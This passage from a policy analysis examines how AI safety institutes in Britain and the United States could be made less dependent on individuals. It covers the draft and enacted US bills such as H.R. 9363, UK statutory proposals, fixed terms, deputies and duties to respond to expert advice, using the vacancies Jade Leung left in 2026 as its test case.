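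In June Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a much broader draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026). FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* reported that it would have authorised $100 million a year for CAISI for three years. Developers of the largest models would also have faced audits by CAISI-licensed organisations and fines of $1 million per violation. Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported that industry objected to the audits and the data-sharing requirements.

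Obernolte and Trahan then divided the draft into separate bills. The institute's part became H.R. 9363, the House's *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), which Obernolte introduced on 18 June with a Democrat, Valerie Foushee, and three other Republicans. The duties on developers went into another bill, the FRONTIER Act. The split probably helped the institute, because the House Science Committee approved H.R. 9363 29–0 a week later. But the bill authorised only a fifth of the annual sum in the original draft. In *Opening Statement of Chairman Brian Babin at Full Committee Markup*, Babin, the committee's chairman, said CAISI should perhaps get more than the proposed increases, but he put the question off to avoid endangering the bill.

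Even $20 million would not be guaranteed, because authorising money only permits Congress to spend it. Congress must then pass a separate law each year to provide it, and OTA lost its budget at that second step.

The U.S. House of Representatives' draft text of 16 June is strongest on access. It would give the institute's director a right to take part in any interagency process on AI policy set up by the president's office, and to send findings directly to the National Security Council and OSTP. These rights would belong to whoever held the post, so they would not depend on the director's friendship with the commerce secretary. If the draft had been law in October 2026, the institute would have had a good claim to a seat on Trump's Super Intelligence Force, whose announced members included nobody from the Commerce Department.

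The draft does less to protect the director. The commerce secretary would have three months to appoint a director, but the text sets no term of office and does not restrict the secretary's power to dismiss them. It also does not require the White House to respond to what the director sends. The section would lapse five years after becoming law, so a future Congress could end the institute by not renewing it.

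Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the Science Committee's AI bills had reached the full House by 17 September. Obernolte hoped to combine them with other measures for a vote in December. Any bills that have not passed when this Congress ends in early January 2027 will expire and have to be reintroduced.

Democrats will control both chambers by then, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). That need not hurt H.R. 9363, since every Democrat who voted on it in committee supported it. A more ambitious Congress could still bypass the existing institute. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes a proposal from Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar to pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency exists, and another from incoming senator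 Abdul El-Sayed for an independent safety agency. A new agency might well absorb the institute's testers, but Congress would have to specify that if it wanted to keep the team together.

### Britain's unkept promise

The British government has not yet acted on its promise to put AISI into law, a step meant to make the institute less dependent on individuals. Antony Declercq, AISI's head of institutional strategy, led the government's work on designing institutions for AI security regulation. He has since moved to RAND Europe, a research organisation, according to RAND. He no longer leads that work from inside government, but he can still publish on the subject and advise from outside.

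The closest thing to a live proposal in Parliament is a set of amendments to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Mondaq's *Digital Explainer* reports that Lord Tarassenko sought three of them in the House of Lords, numbered 12, 85 and 86, linked to statutory powers for AISI. Adding these powers to an existing bill would be faster than waiting for a new one. But the government had already added 64 amendments, and some ministers and officials did not want to widen the bill much further. Burnham had also abolished DSIT, the department originally responsible for the bill.

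Two parliamentary committees want new AI legislation but would give the central role to different bodies. The Commons business and science committee called for an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next session, according to Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*. Under its plan, ministers would decide which risks society should accept, AISI would supply technical evidence, and a separate regulator could delay or stop a model. The Joint Committee on Human Rights recommended a single independent oversight body established by law, as ITPro's *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law* reported in September. Parliament could pass a strong AI law and create a new regulator without making AISI any safer from closure.

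A private member's bill from the Labour MP Alex Sobel would ban artificial superintelligence and restrict the work leading to it. Enforcing the bill would take people with AISI's skills, but it was unlikely to get far without government support, according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*.

Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, promised in October to "legislate wherever necessary". Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute replied that his announcement contained no timetable, no new regulatory power and no obligation on developers, according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*.

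### What a law could cost

Ministers can redirect AISI with an announcement, as Peter Kyle did in February 2025. A detailed statute would slow such changes. H.R. 9363 would also add work, because its draft text requires the director to consult OSTP, three departments and the intelligence agencies, and to consult AI developers before publishing any standards.

Good drafting can avoid much of the delay. The same text leaves it to the director to define "frontier" systems and update the definition, so Congress would not need to vote again when the technology changed. In Britain, a 1975 act lets the government move legal duties between ministers by order, so Burnham could have moved a statutory AISI to the centre of government almost as easily as he moved the present one.

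The effect on hiring depends on what the law allows. H.R. 9363 would let the institute pay up to 15 scientists and engineers as much as the vice president's salary without following the normal federal rules. Obernolte proposed an amendment to remove the limit of 15 but withdrew it because nobody yet knew the right number, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Fifteen specialists on that pay would be a large gain for a small institute, but a future director might need fifty and would have to ask Congress to raise the limit.

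Britain has already used a statute to give a public body more freedom in hiring. The act that created the research funder ARIA in 2022 placed it outside the civil service, which gave it more control over pay. The act also barred ministers from dissolving ARIA by order during its first ten years. A similar act could protect AISI, but leaving the civil service might make it harder for AISI's staff to work with the intelligence agencies and see secret material.

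The most serious objection is that companies might stop cooperating. A developer that would show a weakness to testers who can only advise may hide it from testers who can fine the company or stop a release. H.R. 9363 deals with this by giving the institute no regulatory power. Its draft also bars the government from publishing a company's information without its consent, and from using that information to regulate related activity. These terms should reassure developers, but they would also prevent regulators from acting on evidence of a danger that a developer had handed over. Members of Congress who wanted more test results published might not get them, since the draft leaves publication to the director.

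The Commons committee's separate regulator would give British companies less reassurance, because AISI's evidence would still inform ministers' decisions about them. But the committee also wants legal powers of access to models, which would make AISI's goodwill with developers less important. Parliament could also establish AISI in law without giving it such powers. An act of two or three pages could set it up, state its purpose and require it to report to Parliament without changing anything that companies have to do, so the objection about cooperation would hardly apply.

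### Terms, deputies and divided jobs

Fixed terms that run past an election are meant to let experts give unwelcome advice without losing their jobs, but they work only if the head of government respects them. Erika McEntarfer, the head of the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, was in the second year of a four-year term when Trump dismissed her in August 2025, hours after her agency reported weak jobs figures. The head of an AI testing institute who published an awkward result could be dismissed in the same way.

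Fixed terms suit an institute's director better than a personal adviser. A new prime minister who inherits an adviser with a term running until 2030 can stop inviting that person to meetings. A fixed term also can't make anyone stay. Matt Clifford left about halfway through his one-year appointment, and most of the technical experts Britain has lost chose to go. Fixed terms would have been more useful in the United States, where politics seems to have ended Collin Burns's appointment within days.

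A deputy deals with resignations more directly, because someone who already knows the work takes over the day the post falls vacant. When Mark Walport gave up the chief scientific adviser's post in 2017, Chris Whitty, the health department's chief scientist, covered for about six months until Patrick Vallance arrived. Britain could do this easily because most departments had their own chief scientist. American law makes the "first assistant" the default stand-in for most posts that need Senate confirmation, normally for up to 210 days. The rule does not cover CAISI's director, whose post does not need Senate confirmation.

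Deputies cost a salary and take a scarce expert away from other work. They are also of little use if they only see the papers. An AI adviser's deputy would need to hold the same security clearance, know the company contacts, and attend enough meetings for the prime minister to recognise them. Some advisers would resist having a deputy, because one the leader trusts could replace them. A deputy whom the adviser personally brought in may also leave when the adviser does.

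If different people serve as adviser and institute leader, one departure doesn't leave both posts empty. But this arrangement gives up the speed of having one person in both posts, as in Jade Leung's case, and the adviser may gradually come to know less about the institute's tests. Weekly meetings with the institute's scientists and a right to read full reports would let the adviser keep most of that speed. But if the adviser and institute leader spend so much time together that they start to think alike, the head of government loses a second opinion.

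Part-time roles like those of Leung and Paul Christiano can keep a departing expert's knowledge available while a successor learns the job. They are useful mainly in the first few months, because an expert who no longer sees the tests every week soon knows less about the latest models than the staff do. An expert who takes a role at an AI company, as Christiano did, has to stay out of some of the most important work. A part-time role can also make a vacancy look less urgent than it is.

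### Advice that ministers have to answer

A panel survives the loss of any one member, but Nixon removed a whole panel at once because he controlled every seat. Staggered terms would make that harder. The European Union's scientific panel on AI does not stagger its terms, and those of all 60 first members end together in 2028. Outside panel members also have other jobs, and may not be available when the prime minister needs an answer the same day.

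Britain's Climate Change Act of 2008 set up an expert panel, the Climate Change Committee, and requires ministers to respond to it. The committee must report to Parliament on progress by the end of June each year, and the government must publish its response by 15 October. If ministers set a legal limit on emissions that differs from the committee's recommendation, they must explain why. Members of Parliament therefore know what the experts advised and when an answer is due, whoever is in office.

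The committee had a much longer leadership gap than the one after Leung. John Gummer, its chair for more than a decade, left in 2023. Piers Forster, a climate scientist already on the committee, acted as chair for about two years until Nigel Topping took over. The chief executive was also temporary for part of 2024. The committee still published its annual reports, because the law set the date and the staff who wrote them had stayed.

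Ministers must reply to the committee's advice, but they don't have to take it. The committee has repeatedly told governments that their policies were too weak to meet their own targets, and sometimes got little more than a polite answer. The law itself could also be repealed. Kemi Badenoch, the leader of the Conservative opposition, promised in October 2025 to repeal the 2008 act, but she would need a majority in Parliament and a public debate, neither of which Nixon needed to get rid of his committee.

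AISI could work on a similar timetable, publishing a yearly assessment of what advanced models can do and which protections are missing. The government could have three months to respond, and a secret annex could go to the parliamentary committee that oversees the intelligence agencies. AISI's letter to Burnham served part of the same purpose without a law, but only because he chose to publish it. H.R. 9363 would require the commerce secretary to report to Congress each year on the institute's budget, its staffing gaps and emerging AI capabilities. Those reports would come from a politician rather than the testers, and the president would not have to respond.

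However, a yearly report is too slow for a model due out in three weeks, and a public report cannot reveal how to break the model's safeguards. Authors who know that ministers must respond in public may also soften their conclusions or save the bluntest ones for a private meeting.

### Would any of this have filled Leung's posts sooner?

The table applies each remedy to the two posts that Leung left in September 2026, prime minister's AI adviser and AISI's chief technology officer.

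| Remedy | Effect on the length of the two vacancies |
|---|---|
| Statutory footing for AISI | None, unless the act set a deadline for filling posts |
| Fixed term | None, because Leung resigned |
| Deputy and planned handover | Could have covered both posts from the first day |
| Separate holders | Only one of the posts would have fallen vacant |
| Panel | None, but Burnham would have had other experts to ask |
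| Published advice and a duty to reply | None |
| Part-time role for Leung | None, and possibly slower recruitment |

A law for AISI, the remedy Parliament has discussed most, would have helped least here. The institute was never in danger of closing in 2026, and OSTP went two years without a director even though a law had created that post. A statutory deadline might have put some pressure on the Cabinet Office. The reason to pass a law is to protect AISI from a future government that wants to close it or stop it from saying something.

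A deputy would have made the most difference. The official announcement came a week before Leung's last day as a full-time adviser, which was far too little time to find a successor. A deputy in each role would have given AISI's engineers an acting chief and given Burnham someone to ask about test results while he looked for a permanent adviser. Leung was already at AISI and able to take over when Clifford left, but nobody appears to have been preparing to succeed her.

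Having a different person in each job would have helped almost as much. If Leung had been only the prime minister's adviser, AISI would have kept its technical chief, who could have briefed Burnham until he chose a new adviser and helped him judge the candidates. But Starmer might have spent months in 2025 looking for a second person with the right skills, which would have offset some of the time saved in 2026.

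Neither change needs an act of Parliament. Two deputies on AISI's top technical salary would cost £290,000 a year before pensions, less than 0.5% of the institute's regular budget. Finding them would be harder, because AISI would probably have to take both from its own research teams, and they would then do less testing. The deputy in No 10 would also have to earn Burnham's trust before that trust was needed.
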